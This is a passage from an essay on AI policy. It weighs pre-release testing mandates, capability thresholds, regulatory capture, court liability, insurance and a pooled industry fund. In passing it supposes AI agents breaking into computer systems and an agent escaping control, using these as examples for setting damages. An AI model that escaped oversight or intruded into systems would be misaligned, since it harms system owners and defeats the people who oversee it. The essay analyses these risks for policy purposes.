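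His proposal of 30 November goes further. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run the tests. Evaluators would work inside the companies, which would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop its successors. The government could block training or release if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

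That last power would create something like a performance standard, which the state laws lack. It would also require the government to choose the limits. OpenAI proposed a way to do this on the same day. According to NDTV Profit, it wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds, and it suggests basing these partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better.

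Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text. But it is a proxy, like a laboratory crash test. A developer can make a model much better at hacking by training it through trial and error or giving it better tools, without improving how well it predicts ordinary text. OpenAI would therefore use the score alongside other tests. It also presents its thresholds as shared industry standards, so its November proposal does not call for the law to require testing. In September, however, its leaders had said that the government should regulate advanced models and that independent testers should examine them before release.

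Large developers already test their models, so a legal requirement to test would add little unless it changed how long the tests last or what happens when a model fails. A minimum testing period would rule out reviews as short as the few days OpenAI reportedly allowed for some models in 2025, but it would also delay safe models.

A testing requirement is much weaker if the tester cannot block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI must test each model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. If CAISI were too understaffed to meet its deadlines, the requirement would be almost meaningless. The institute also suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, since there are only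 about five frontier developers.

Critics of the companies want more than tests. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, told the Associated Press in September that the companies were promising to choose their own evaluators instead of asking for more oversight from the government agency able to provide it. Amodei's November proposal would partly address this, since the government would run the tests or license the testers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thinks such talk uses up political will that could achieve something better. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

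### Who could afford the rules

The main objection to safety rules is that they protect the companies that ask for them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because big developers can absorb its fixed costs and start-ups cannot. He also said the plan would not work for the many small models that businesses customise for themselves. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the leading companies were building a "moat" and using safety as the reason.

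Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small firms. Suppose compliance takes 20 people at $1 million each a year and an outside audit costs another $5 million. These are guesses, and they leave out the cost of any delay. The total of $25 million would be 5% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but only about 0.04% for Anthropic at its recent revenue rate. A company that earns slightly less than $500 million would avoid most of the cost, then take it on all at once when its revenue crossed that threshold.

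But few start-ups would reach the point where this matters. Renting chips for a training run of 10^26 operations costs something like $100 million, which keeps out far more competitors than a safety plan does. A bank that adapts someone else's model does not become a frontier developer under California's law, which counts only companies that use that much computing themselves. The wording in Illinois is less clear. In either state, a smaller company that did fall under the law would have to do little more than provide a short report on each model, make honest statements about risk and report incidents.

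Sacks was criticising a federal proposal, which could cover more companies than the state laws do. Congress could avoid most of the problem by using thresholds similar to the states'. But that would leave out smaller models, which also worry safety advocates. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks that require another law.

Open models raise a harder problem than fixed costs, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it. A regulator judging whether a dangerous model has adequate safeguards will therefore find an open release much harder to approve than a service like Claude, even if both models have the same abilities. Rejecting the open release would help companies with closed models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whether or not the danger is real. If it is real, rejection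 might still be the right decision.

The waiting period would instead reduce the lead that a moat is supposed to protect, because it would slow the leading company's use of its best model while rivals could keep catching up. It could also help Chinese developers that the law did not bind. Amodei wants to limit that benefit by blocking sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri disputes that deregulation would win that contest. He argues that leads in AI disappear too quickly to be worth giving up safety for, and cites a gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He adds that clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped to create carmakers such as Tesla. The shrinking gap can support either side. If a lead soon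 vanishes, a country gains little by cutting corners to extend it, but a delay of a few months could also be enough to lose it. The environmental standards created demand for a new product, which a safety plan does not obviously do.

### What a court could make a developer pay

None of the three state laws gives an injured person a right to sue over an unsafe model. Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under their laws, and California leaves penalties to the attorney general, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. Victims can still sue for negligence or a defective product under ordinary law. The safety plans may help them, because a developer that has published its assessment of a danger cannot easily claim it was unaware of it. GM's staff could avoid creating such evidence by not writing down words like "defect", but large AI developers have to write about their risks.

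Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every safety law. This is close to the combination Shavell's model favours. Others have proposed protecting companies that comply, as Schwartzstein and Shleifer do in general terms. A 2025 draft of California's SB 813 would have given developers some protection from injury lawsuits if a licensed private body had certified them. Such protection would give companies a strong reason to seek certification. But it would also remove their reason to do more than the certifier requires, which is risky while nobody knows what the right safeguards are.

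AI developers already face liability lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They allege that it compressed months of safety testing into a week to release the model before a Google launch. OpenAI denies responsibility. An outside rule might have prevented the kind of shortcut they allege, but to win in court the parents have to show both that OpenAI cut the testing and that this contributed to their son's death. In a similar case in Florida, a judge allowed product-liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how careful a chatbot company has to be.

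Developers have paid much more where harm is easier to prove. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, which is 1,500 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Copyright law sets a range of damages for each work, so the authors did not have to prove how much each copy cost them. A legislature could similarly set damages for each computer system that a developer's agents break into.

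Ordinary liability also suits a break-in. Hugging Face could identify its attacker, add up its losses and count on OpenAI being able to pay. Liability would be harder to establish after a biological attack, because the attacker might have used several models as well as published research, and each developer would say that its own model had made no difference.

Even if liability could always be proved, no developer could pay for the worst accidents. Anthropic could not do so even if it put all of its cash, about $212 billion after the November share sale, towards compensation.

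| Deaths | Harm at $14.2 million each | Share that $212 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $710 million | All |
| 10,000 | $142 billion | All |
| 100,000 | $1.42 trillion | 15% |
| 1 million | $14.2 trillion | 1.5% |

In practice, victims would recover less, because suppliers that Anthropic owes for computing would also claim a share. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a disaster with a million deaths by 1 in 10,000. It is worth $1.42 billion to society but saves the company at most $21 million in expected compensation. Shareholders would also lose the value of their shares, which adds to the incentive but still leaves it far below the full harm. Liability can therefore motivate Anthropic to prevent accidents with up to roughly 15,000 deaths, but a worse disaster would cost it nothing extra. A start-up with $500 million could not cover compensation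 for even the smallest loss of life that counts as catastrophic under these laws.

### Whether insurers could do better

Compulsory insurance would guarantee some money for victims, and insurers that had to pay for accidents would have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. This works for cars because insurers have data on millions of crashes, but they have started to withdraw from covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, $300 million would cover 21 deaths.

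Small, frequent harms still look insurable. In 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses that businesses suffer when a chatbot makes mistakes. Claims for such losses will soon provide enough data to set prices, and insurers could then use lower premiums to reward businesses that choose better models.

For large accidents, the limit on an insurance policy also limits how much a developer can save on premiums by being safer. Suppose a law requires $10 billion of cover. An insurer estimates that a careful developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a loss at least that large, and a careless one a 1-in-200 chance. Ignoring smaller claims and the insurer's own costs, their annual premiums would be $10 million and $50 million. Being careful would save $40 million a year, which might pay for better monitoring but not for a six-week delay. The insurer also has no claims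 history to estimate either probability from.

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each large plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. This makes about $16 billion available in total, and the law limits liability beyond that. Five AI developers that pledged $20 billion each could create a $100 billion fund, enough to cover about 7,000 deaths. Each would then have a financial reason to check on the others, which they lack when they race in secret. But if all five shared the cost of an accident equally, the one that caused it would pay only a fifth, so someone would have to decide which developers were riskier and the fund would have to charge them more.

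Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have become a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for. Suppose an escaped agent does $5 million of damage, and such an escape has a 1-in-100,000 chance of leading to a million deaths. The court would add about $140 million in punitive damages. Companies that expected such awards would have a reason to prevent escapes before one caused a disaster they couldn't pay for.

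American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so judges or legislators would have to change the law first. The award also depends heavily on a guess about the chance. If it were 1 in 1,000, the court would add about $14 billion. But a court would make that guess after a real failure, with the company's logs and safety plan in evidence, whereas legislators who set a limit in advance have much less information.
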